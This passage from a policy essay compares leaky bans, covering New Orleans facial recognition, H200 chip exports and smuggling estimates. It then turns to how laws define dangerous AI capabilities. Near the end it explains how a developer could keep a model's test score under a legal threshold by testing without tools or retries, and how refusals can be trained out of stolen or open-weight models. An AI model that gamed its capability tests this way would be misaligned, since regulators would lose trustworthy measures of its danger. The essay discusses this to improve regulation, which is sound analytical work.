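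The ordinance would have let the police or an outside operator scan public places live and send an alert when somebody on a watch list appeared. The permitted targets were wanted people, missing people and suspects in violent crimes. The police would have had to report to the council every quarter. The ordinance would also have barred using the data for immigration enforcement, and using the system against people seeking abortions or having consensual adult sex.

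Supporters credited Project NOLA with finding two escaped prisoners within minutes and with helping after the terrorist attack in the French Quarter on New Year's Day 2025. But Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, pointed out that no public logs showed how often the system had produced matches or how often they were wrong (quoted in Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*). Secrecy had helped the alerts escape scrutiny, and it also left the council with little besides success stories to judge them by.

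The ACLU of Louisiana argued that the city's ban on immigration use could not withstand a state law that took effect on 1 August 2025, which made it a crime for local officials to refuse to cooperate with federal immigration agents. If the group was right, the council could not prevent cameras it authorised from being used for immigration enforcement.

The sponsors pulled the ordinance from the council's June agenda after objections from civil rights groups. The council then postponed the discussion several times, and Thomas, who was running for mayor, withdrew the ordinance in August. His campaign said the proposal needed "further study on impacts" and mentioned the new immigration law. Kirkpatrick's alternative, a network run by the city, stalled because of similar fears that state or federal agencies would take it over. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told NPR, "I think we've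 defaulted to a private model."

The council has not voted to authorise live facial recognition in 2026. It has been more cautious about other police technology. In August it unanimously required quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). On 31 August the city announced that it would not apply for a federal grant that pays for high-tech policing, whose conditions include helping with deportations. Ludwig (2026), in *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police*, reports that the city was short of money and had seriously considered applying.

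The police department's draft policy on locating people with facial recognition could still change practice without a council vote. A department policy can't override an ordinance, so if the ACLU is right that the 2022 ordinance forbids live tracking, the tracking would remain illegal. But officers who follow the policy would have little reason to think they were breaking the law.

### The H200 decision

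On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China in return for a 25 percent surcharge. The same day, prosecutors announced that Alan Hao Hsu had pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reports that the decision followed weeks of discussion with advisers.

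The White House wanted American chips to compete with Huawei's in China. A House Select Committee on China (2025) letter quotes a news report that officials had found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system as good as a comparable Nvidia system with newer chips. The committee objected that Huawei gets such results by linking more and more of its weaker chips together. Within days of the announcement, David Sacks, the White House adviser who had backed the sales, also expressed doubts, saying of China, "They're rejecting our chips," according to Bloomberg Law's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

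The H200 still needs a licence, but the Bureau of Industry and Security has changed how it decides whether to grant one. Until January 2026 it applied a presumption of denial, refusing unless there was a special reason to approve. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The new performance ceiling is more than four times the 4,800 at which any data-centre chip needs a licence.

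To qualify for the new treatment, an exporter has to certify several things:

- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The exports will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers.
- The Chinese buyer will screen its own customers and keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.
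- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment in the United States.

The relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Nvidia's H200s are made in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States first, and the government collects its 25 percent as a tariff when they enter the country. The Bureau kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities in other countries. As a result, Alibaba had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in its Singapore data centre, where American officials could inspect the chips more easily.

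### How many H200s China could buy, and how many it bought

In *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (March 2026), the Institute for Progress estimated from past American sales that the rule's 50 percent cap could permit exports of between 787,000 and one million H200 chips. Nvidia had about 950,000 in stock, so it could have filled most of that quota without making any more. A million chips would have given Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as China's own factories could produce that year.

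The condition about factory capacity could push the real limit much lower than this ceiling. The institute calculated that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, because both use the same scarce memory. If the Bureau applied the condition strictly, Nvidia could sell the H200s it already had but would struggle to justify making more.

Sales were slow to start. A Commerce Department official told Congress on 24 February that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, after the department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler called the number shipped "trivial", according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each in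 the summer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then stopped. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, gave no reason for stopping. At the $27,000 per chip that Chinese buyers were reportedly paying, $2.4 billion would buy about 90,000 H200s, less than a tenth of the institute's upper estimate.

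The Chinese government was the main obstacle by then. It wants companies to depend less on American technology, and it had withheld approval for large imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people saying that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since 600,000 chips at $27,000 each would cost about $16 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted many of them as sold, or the sources may have been wrong.

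The licences didn't end the unofficial trade either. Small quantities of H200s were still entering mainland China through intermediaries. By the end of October, a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. A smuggler who had bought H200s before the reversal could still sell them at a profit, because Beijing's limits kept legal supply short.

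### Correction or reward

These reversals can be seen as normal corrections of rules that turned out to be too strict. New Orleans' council members answer to voters who were worried about murder, and they voted in public. On chips, Kessler argued that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" in the Bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which had also opposed San Francisco's facial recognition ban, supported selling the H200 because American chipmakers could spend the revenue on research. Its *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) objected only to the government taking a share.

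The other interpretation is that people who evade a ban or lobby against it eventually get what they want. A police lawyer drafted the bill to legalise alerts that the police had probably been receiving illegally. Jensen Huang lobbied for months before the Bureau eased its H200 policy, and the approved buyers included Alibaba, which the Pentagon identified as a Chinese military company in June (Foundation for Defense of Democracies, 2026). The Bureau didn't have to ask for public comment on the January rule, but it had made the 2022 controls under the same law, so the complaint about a lack of democratic process applies equally to the ban and its reversal.

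Evasion and lobbying are separate explanations for loosening a ban, and the evidence for them differs. The White House justified the H200 decision by pointing to Huawei, not smuggling, and lobbying is a more plausible influence on it than evasion. Hsu still faced prison despite the decision. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council official, told CyberScoop that prosecutors have to enforce the law as it stood at the time. In *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, she argued that people who favour some legal sales should still want smugglers punished, because nobody can monitor where smuggled chips end up. In New Orleans, evasion clearly led to the 2025 bill, but the bill failed, and officers kept getting help from Project NOLA without it.

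Knowing whether the original reason for the ban had weakened would help distinguish a correction from a reward. For the H200, the key document is the White House's assessment of Huawei. The decision looks like a correction if government analysts wrote the assessment before Nvidia began lobbying and tests of Huawei's systems supported it, but more like a reward if the figures came from Nvidia. The public evidence so far counts against the assessment, because Chinese companies probably wouldn't pay triple for H200s if Huawei could supply enough chips of the same quality.

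In New Orleans, it is not known how many of Project NOLA's matches were right, how many were wrong, or how many of the arrests would have happened anyway. The council could have required the police to collect these figures during a trial period before it voted on a permanent change. Accountability for the earlier alerts also matters. The police department dismissed the complaints against officers who had sent photographs to Project NOLA, so an officer who saw the law change afterwards could reasonably conclude that ignoring the earlier rules had carried no risk.

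## How much gets through, and what the bans still achieve

Leakage is the amount of a forbidden activity that continues despite a ban. You can't tell from leakage alone whether a ban works. For example, police in a city that bans facial recognition might still get 20 searches a year in secret. The ban has prevented nearly all searches if police would otherwise have run 2,000, but none if they would have run only 20. Both the actual number of searches and the number without a ban are hard to estimate, because people who break a ban hide it and nobody can observe what they would have done without one.

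The estimates are better for chips than for searches, because chips are expensive physical goods that cross borders and smugglers have to find buyers for them.

### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. It combines two estimates of this total, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on chips reaching users in China.

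The diversion estimate starts from publicly alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 90 percent of this, but how many chips were diverted in either case is uncertain. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case reached China. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000. Epoch AI assumed that anywhere from none to all of the other 50,000 went to China. Jensen Huang suggested to the Senate that some of them may have been sitting in boxes.

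Epoch AI then adjusted for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody has discovered. Simplified, the calculation is:

total smuggled = amount in known cases × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. If a quarter of all smuggling is detected, the total is 600,000. The total is 1.5 million if a tenth is detected, and less than 190,000 if four-fifths is. Epoch AI's diversion estimate has a median of 530,000 and almost the same range as this example, so most of its uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Its central guess for that rate, 25 percent, is based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling.

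The resale estimate starts from dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal, so reporters can find the dealers. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI multiplied a plausible number of dealers by a plausible number of chips per dealer, usually between about 200 and 12,000 a year. For example, 70 dealers selling 1,500 chips each would sell 105,000 a year. Epoch AI then raised the result to include companies that smuggle chips for themselves. Its median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

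The diversion and resale estimates, like ChinaTalk's estimate of rented chips, are Monte Carlo simulations, which draw random values to produce a range of possible totals. Epoch AI averaged the two ranges, giving more weight to diversion. Averaging narrows the result, because a very low draw for diversion is usually averaged with a more ordinary one for resale. The two estimates also rely on some of the same evidence and include several of the same smugglers. For both reasons, the real uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

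The median estimate of smuggled computing power would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. ChinaTalk puts the smuggled share lower, at about a sixth, largely because its total also includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) thinks that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of the computing power available to China.

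### Why the estimates seem to disagree

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives an earlier, much lower figure, but it isn't directly comparable because it counts chips rather than H100-equivalents and covers one year instead of two. Its median estimate is about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, in a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

The table gives all three estimates in H100-equivalents, using Epoch AI's conversions. The unit matters because smugglers switched to newer, more powerful chips. An A100 has about a third of the computing power of an H100, so the 400 A100s that allegedly reached China through the Florida company Janford count as 126 H100-equivalents. By 2025, smugglers were moving many B200s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

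| Median estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 | – | 169,000 |
| H100-equivalents in 2024 | 103,000 | – | 159,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents in 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |

The chip counts are fairly close. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI assumed that the newest models made up a larger share of smuggled chips. The agreement on chip counts is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method for its resale estimate, ChinaTalk based its work on CNAS's, and all three depend heavily on the same newspaper investigations.

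For separate evidence, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS considers these numbers unreliable because dealers can advertise chips they don't have.

### Customs records

Customs records offer a way to estimate smuggling without relying on indictments or news reports. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Super Micro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents.

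Smuggling would explain why the Chinese figure is larger. Smugglers have a reason to lie when the goods leave Malaysia, because they have no American licence to send them to China. The importer in China has much less reason to lie. Since 14 July 2025, exporters of these chips have also needed a Malaysian permit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers declared as electric components.

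But the records of two countries can disagree for innocent reasons. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) explains that China records where goods were made, while an exporting country records where it ships them. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a dealer in Singapore, who sells it on to China, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. The server category also includes ordinary machines that need no licence. Large gaps exist elsewhere too. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, attributes part of the gap between American and Chinese records to under-reported American imports.

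Prices help separate AI servers from ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis calculate that the servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian records cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server. However, the price jumped in 2026, so it is better evidence of recent smuggling than of what was in the shipments Juniewicz counted. SemiAnalysis also estimates, partly from private data, that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China, enough power for roughly a million H100s.

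Investigators who trace individual shipments find far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. That total and the shipment that Malaysia intercepted are each less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian records. Judging the scale of smuggling by confirmed shipments alone would make it seem trivial.

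### Searches in cities with and without bans

Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for facial recognition. A detective can ask for a search by email, without a payment or a customs check. In Austin and San Francisco, the two cities with the best evidence, the known and alleged searches total about two dozen. The table compares these two cities with three that had no ban or allowed some searches, using 2020 census populations. New York's figure comes from its police department.

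| City | Rule at the time | Known searches | Period | Searches a year per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | No ban | 9,850 requests | 2019 | 112 |
| New Orleans | Allowed for listed crimes | 19 requests | 2023 | 5 |
| Milwaukee | No ban | 18 investigations | About three years | 1 |
| Austin | Ban | 13 results | About 20 months | 0.8 |
| San Francisco | Ban | 5 admitted requests | July 2019 to early 2023 | 0.2 |

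Austin's ban prevented more than 99 percent of searches if New York is the baseline, but hardly any if Milwaukee is. Milwaukee is the more natural comparison because its police, like Austin's, relied on other agencies' software, whereas New York has a unit devoted almost entirely to such searches. But Milwaukee kept such poor records that its true number of searches could be several times higher, and Austin's true number could be too.

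Disclosed cases are a lower bound on the number of violations. Austin's count covers only one suburb's records, San Francisco's covers only what the police chose to admit, and no violations are known in cities that nobody has investigated.

Counting requests also misses the largest kind of search, which nobody has to request. In New Orleans, a single Project NOLA camera could check thousands of faces in a day, and the 19 official requests in the table include none of these checks.

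There seems to be no published study of how the bans affected police searches, arrests or crime, so there is little evidence on whether they left crimes unsolved or did no harm. Such a study would be difficult to do well because few departments logged their searches before the bans, and most bans came in 2020, when the pandemic, the protests and a sharp rise in murders were changing crime and policing everywhere. The effect may also be too small to detect. New Orleans got one useful match in 2023, too few to show up in a city's crime statistics.

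### Whether leakage makes a ban futile

Some critics think that leakage makes bans pointless or merely symbolic. Ricky Burgess made roughly this argument about Pittsburgh's ban, which left police free to use the state's facial recognition. There is some support for his argument in the table, where a city with a ban and a city without one may have borrowed searches at about the same rate.

The strongest evidence that chip bans are futile comes from Chinese AI models. Developers start training a model by filling it with random numbers, and the pattern of these numbers depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of the pattern survive training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, reports that six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group match Blackwell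 chips, the generation that includes the B200. Exporting these chips to China requires a licence, and no such licence has been reported. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

The traces don't show where the chips were, so the companies may have rented them legally in another country. They also identify only the chips on which a model's training began, and the developer could have done the rest on others. But if the aim was to keep the best chips from China's leading laboratories, it doesn't matter much whether the laboratories smuggled or rented them.

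Defenders of the controls answer that a ban can work without stopping everyone if it makes the banned item slower, riskier or more expensive to get. Epoch AI found that smuggled chips could sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At twice the price, a laboratory with a fixed budget gets half as many chips.

This premium hasn't always been so visible. In a September 2024 article that CNAS cites, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. At the time, Chinese companies could still buy the H20 legally and had large stocks of the A800 and H800. By October 2026, the price of a server with eight H200s in China had tripled in a year.

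China's overall position is better evidence that the controls have had an effect. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Even if customs data missed every smuggled chip, adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling would raise China's share to only about 13 percent. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts China's share of the chips at about 18 percent. Those chips supply only 10 percent of the computing power because many are weaker models, partly as a result of the export controls.

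China can't easily make up the difference at home. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. The United States would probably have had more computing power than China even without the controls, because its companies spend more. But because Chinese substitutes are weak, the controls probably explain a good part of the gap.

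Chinese laboratories have also reported shortages. Moonshot and Z.AI expect delays to their next models, and in July 2026 Beijing allowed purchases of the H200 to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", as The Star's *Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200* (2026) reports. Beijing caused some of this shortage by holding back imports that Washington was willing to license. Still, the laboratories wouldn't have a bottleneck if smugglers could supply all the chips they wanted.

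The case that city bans make facial recognition harder for police to use is weaker. San Francisco's police did dismantle their own system when the ban began. If the slow official procedure in New Orleans put some detectives off, having to find a helpful officer in another town probably discourages some too, though it may not discourage those who already have a contact there.

The chip controls have limited how much computing power China has, but they have not kept its best laboratories from using the best chips. City bans have stopped some departments from running their own systems, but nobody knows how many searches they have prevented. Whether such partial limits are enough depends on the kind of harm a ban is meant to prevent.

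### Harms that add up and harms that need one success

Some harms grow in proportion to how often a technology is used. If one facial recognition search in a thousand leads to a wrongful arrest, 10,000 searches lead to about ten. A ban that still lets 10 percent of those searches through prevents about nine of the ten arrests. The remaining arrest is still terrible for the person arrested, but the ban has done a lot of good.

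Other harms need only one success. Suppose 100 groups would try to carry out a mass poisoning if a certain technology were freely available, and each would have a 5 percent chance of succeeding. A ban stops some of them from trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^(n × L)

where p is each group's chance of success, n is the number of attempts without a ban and L is the leakage rate. The table also shows what happens if each group's chance is only 0.1 percent.

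| Leakage rate | Attempts left | Harm left if it adds up | Chance of at least one success (p = 5%) | Chance of at least one success (p = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no ban) | 100 | 100% | 99% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 10 | 10% | 40% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 5% | 0.1% |

A ban with 10 percent leakage prevents 90 percent of a harm that grows in proportion to use. But if 100 groups would each have a 5 percent chance of carrying out a mass poisoning without the ban, the same leakage only cuts the risk of at least one attack from near certainty to 40 percent. Even 1 percent leakage leaves a risk of one in twenty, which few people would accept for an event that could kill thousands.

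In the last column, where success is unlikely even without a ban, a ban reduces the risk almost in proportion to the share of attempts it stops. A leaky ban can therefore still help prevent a single catastrophe. It fails most clearly when so many people would try, or so many would succeed, that even the few attempts that get past the ban are likely to include a success.

The calculation is probably too optimistic in one respect. Bans tend to stop casual offenders first, so the ten groups that carry on may be more capable than the ninety that give up. If each of the ten had a 10 percent chance rather than a 5 percent chance, the risk would be 65 percent.

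City bans mostly target harms that add up, such as wrongful arrests. The mass surveillance that Brian Hofer feared in Oakland is another, because a few emailed photographs can't track a whole population. Since a live camera network can, letting one through matters more for mass surveillance than letting through a hundred emailed photographs.

The chip controls involve both kinds. If the goal is to limit how many powerful models Chinese companies can train and how many people can use them, every chip that doesn't arrive helps. If the goal is to prevent even one such model, the controls would have to be almost perfect. Unemployment Labs estimates that the final training run of Moonshot's Kimi K3 needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips. The higher figure is about 7,500 H100-equivalents, so Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling would supply 88 such runs. If inspectors had stopped 98 percent of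 the smuggled chips, the remaining 13,000 H100-equivalents would still have been enough for one. (A laboratory also needs chips for experiments before the final run, and it has to get enough of them into one place.)

Even when one successful attempt is enough to cause the harm, delay has some value if people use the time to prepare. If a ban postpones the first success by a year, others could spend that year stockpiling an antidote or repairing the software that an attacker would exploit.

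## Defining a dangerous AI capability in law

To forbid a dangerous AI capability, a law has to name something an inspector can examine. The main candidates are a use of AI, a product, a test result, a model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and the training run itself.

Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI from helping criminals break into hospital computers. It could forbid people to use AI for such attacks, or forbid companies to sell AI tools designed for those attacks. It could forbid the release of any model that breaks into a test network. It could restrict every model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, because such models are more likely to be good at hacking. Or it could require permission to start a training run that large.

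| What the law forbids | What an inspector looks at | How someone could lawfully step around it |
|---|---|---|
| A use | Records of what people did with the AI | Do something similar that the definition leaves out |
| A product | Advertising, design and safeguards | Sell a general tool that can do the same thing |
| A tested capability | Scores on a set test | Lower the score without removing the ability |
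| A model above a compute threshold | Training records | Train just below the line, or build on another company's model |
| A training run | Plans, chips and electricity use | Divide the run into smaller ones, or move it abroad |

A ban on a use closely matches the harm it is meant to prevent, but by the time anyone breaks the ban, the tool exists and other people may have it too. A ban on training runs applies before the model exists, when nobody knows whether it will be dangerous, so the ban will also stop some harmless models.

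The police and chip cases suggest testing any of these definitions by asking whether a developer can remove the feature that the law names and keep the function that worried the legislature. Veritone did this with software that does not use faces, and Nvidia did it by slowing the links on its A100 chip.

### The EU ban on live facial recognition

Article 5 of the EU AI Act lists the AI practices that the EU forbids outright. Its clause on live facial recognition by police forbids only the use of these systems, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. Companies can therefore still sell them.

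The EU AI Act's ban on remote biometric identification applies only if four conditions are all met, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The system has to identify people at a distance by comparing them with a database, and do so in real time, in a place open to the public, and for law enforcement.

There are three exceptions. Police may look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may try to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life. And they may look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state has to pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. A court or independent authority has to approve each use, though in an emergency the police can start first and must ask for approval within 24 hours. Two trained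 people must also confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In 2022, New Orleans considered requiring similar approval from a judge but dropped the idea.

Police can avoid the ban by filming a demonstration and running the faces through the same software the next day, because the search then no longer happens in real time. The Act classes such later searches as high-risk, as the law firm Freshfields notes, so police may run them if they meet certain conditions. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 rule out adding a short artificial delay to avoid the ban. Generally, the delay has to be long enough that the person has probably left the place where they were filmed.

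The distinction between live and later searches makes sense if the worry is that police will follow people around a city, because officers can't use yesterday's match to find where someone is now, but it makes less sense if the worry is that people will be afraid to attend a protest. In 2025, Hungary changed its laws to let police use facial recognition on people at banned Pride events. According to Biometric Update, a Commission spokesperson told Euronews that the legality of this under the AI Act would depend on whether the police used live or retrospective software. But a marcher who expects a fine in the post has much the same reason to stay at home as one who expects an officer to stop them. For protests, the doubt in the subtitle of Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), "Much ado about nothing?", seems fair.

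The clause also has a gap for private operators. It covers anyone acting on behalf of the police, but not a shop or nonprofit that looks for criminals on its own initiative. A European version of Project NOLA would therefore raise the same question as the original in New Orleans about whether it was working for the police or only sending them tips.

Enforcement has barely begun. The bans in Article 5 took effect in February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them started only on 2 August 2026. Member states had to name their enforcement authorities by August 2025, yet the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 in March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025), three civil liberties groups asked the Commission to take legal action against Hungary.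 No fine under the facial recognition clause seems to have been reported by early December 2026.

### Tools that make sexual images of real people

The EU's newest prohibition is a product ban prompted by the misuse of a general-purpose tool. In late December 2025, the AI chatbot Grok gained picture-editing features, and people used them to make and share sexualised images of women and girls on the social network X. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) calls the result an "avalanche". *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation in January, but under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms.

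Article 5 already banned AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) concluded that this ban did not cover image tools, because they don't manipulate their victims into doing anything. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore added a ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent.

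A company breaks the ban if it offers a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. It also breaks the ban if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without "significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break the ban only if they are trying to make the material.

The rule on foreseeable results makes this definition much harder to design around than one based on purpose alone. A company can't avoid the ban by calling its nudification app a photo editor or by adding fifty other features, because the definition depends on what the system produces, and a developer can't remove that output without removing the function.

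According to the regulation's preamble, the ban should not stop companies from developing the ability to generate images, so a company may build a model that can make the forbidden material if it does not release it. This limit is reasonable for sexual images, since the harm comes from making and sharing them. It would be a more serious gap in a ban on help with biological weapons, because a single theft of the model could be enough to cause the harm. The British offence announced in 2025 also covers creating the tools.

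It is also unclear how far the ban covers models released without an app. The AI Act generally treats a model as one component of an AI system, which also needs something like a user interface. The research group AI Forensics audited apps on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and small apps, and found that only 3 percent moderated their own output, according to The Next Web. If a regulator removes one of these apps, the model it relied on remains available for other apps. An open-weight image model may need a little extra training before it produces explicit pictures, and the regulation doesn't specify how much training counts as "significant". The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

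On the afternoon the ban took effect, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten sites together had more than six million visits from the EU in October. One day is too short to judge the ban, though the operators had known about it since July. The Commission has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information on how they prevent the spread of such tools.

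The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two. A nudification site with an annual turnover of €1 million therefore faces a fine of at most €70,000, which it might earn back in a month.

### Capability tests and company frameworks

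A law could instead forbid the release of any model that reaches a set level on a test. AI companies already draw such lines in their own safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

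This definition depends on what a model can do, not on how the developer trained it, how large it is or what customers are supposed to use it for. OpenAI has rated two of its general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical. The UK AI Security Institute supported that rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), after both models took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

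OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra anyway. A model that crosses one of OpenAI's levels needs certain safeguards but isn't banned. OpenAI also writes the definitions and judges the results, and its 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A legislature that copied OpenAI's definition into law would have to take those decisions away from the company.

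A law would also need more precise wording. The institute tested the models with their safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. OpenAI accepted the rating, but a company facing a ban could argue that a simulated network with no active defenders is neither well-defended nor part of the real world.

Developers could lower a model's test score without making the model safer. Suppose a law forbids any model that completes at least half the steps of a simulated attack. A developer tests its model without tools or retries, and the model completes 45 percent. Customers then connect it to a web browser and standard hacking programs and let it retry failed steps, and it completes 70 percent. The model is legal even though the law was meant to forbid it, and the developer has told the truth about its test. An inspector would need to run the test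 with the tools and the number of attempts that a capable attacker would have.

The hardest choice is whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off. A model with safeguards on may pass because it refuses to help, but somebody who steals it, or downloads an open-weight version, can train the refusals away. Testing with safeguards off measures what the model could do for such a person, but the ban would then cover the most capable models on the market, which many people use for ordinary work and which the legislature may not have intended to forbid.

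The law also needs to specify what happens when the result is unclear. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. A law that required proof of danger would have allowed the model, while one that required proof of safety would have blocked it, perhaps unnecessarily.

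### General-purpose models and specialist bans

Legislators may prefer to restrict only specialist tools, since that leaves ordinary chatbots alone. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, took a similar approach to biology. Its reporting rules covered most models only if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the threshold was 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses.

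A developer could have avoided the lower threshold by adding ordinary text until biological sequences made up less than half of the training data. The model might have been just as good at biology, or perhaps better, because it would also have been trained on biology textbooks.

Developers may circumvent a narrow ban without trying to. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) showed that OpenAI's general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, work that scientists usually do with specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets OpenAI chose. About 11 percent of the designs worked, according to the news site UA.News.

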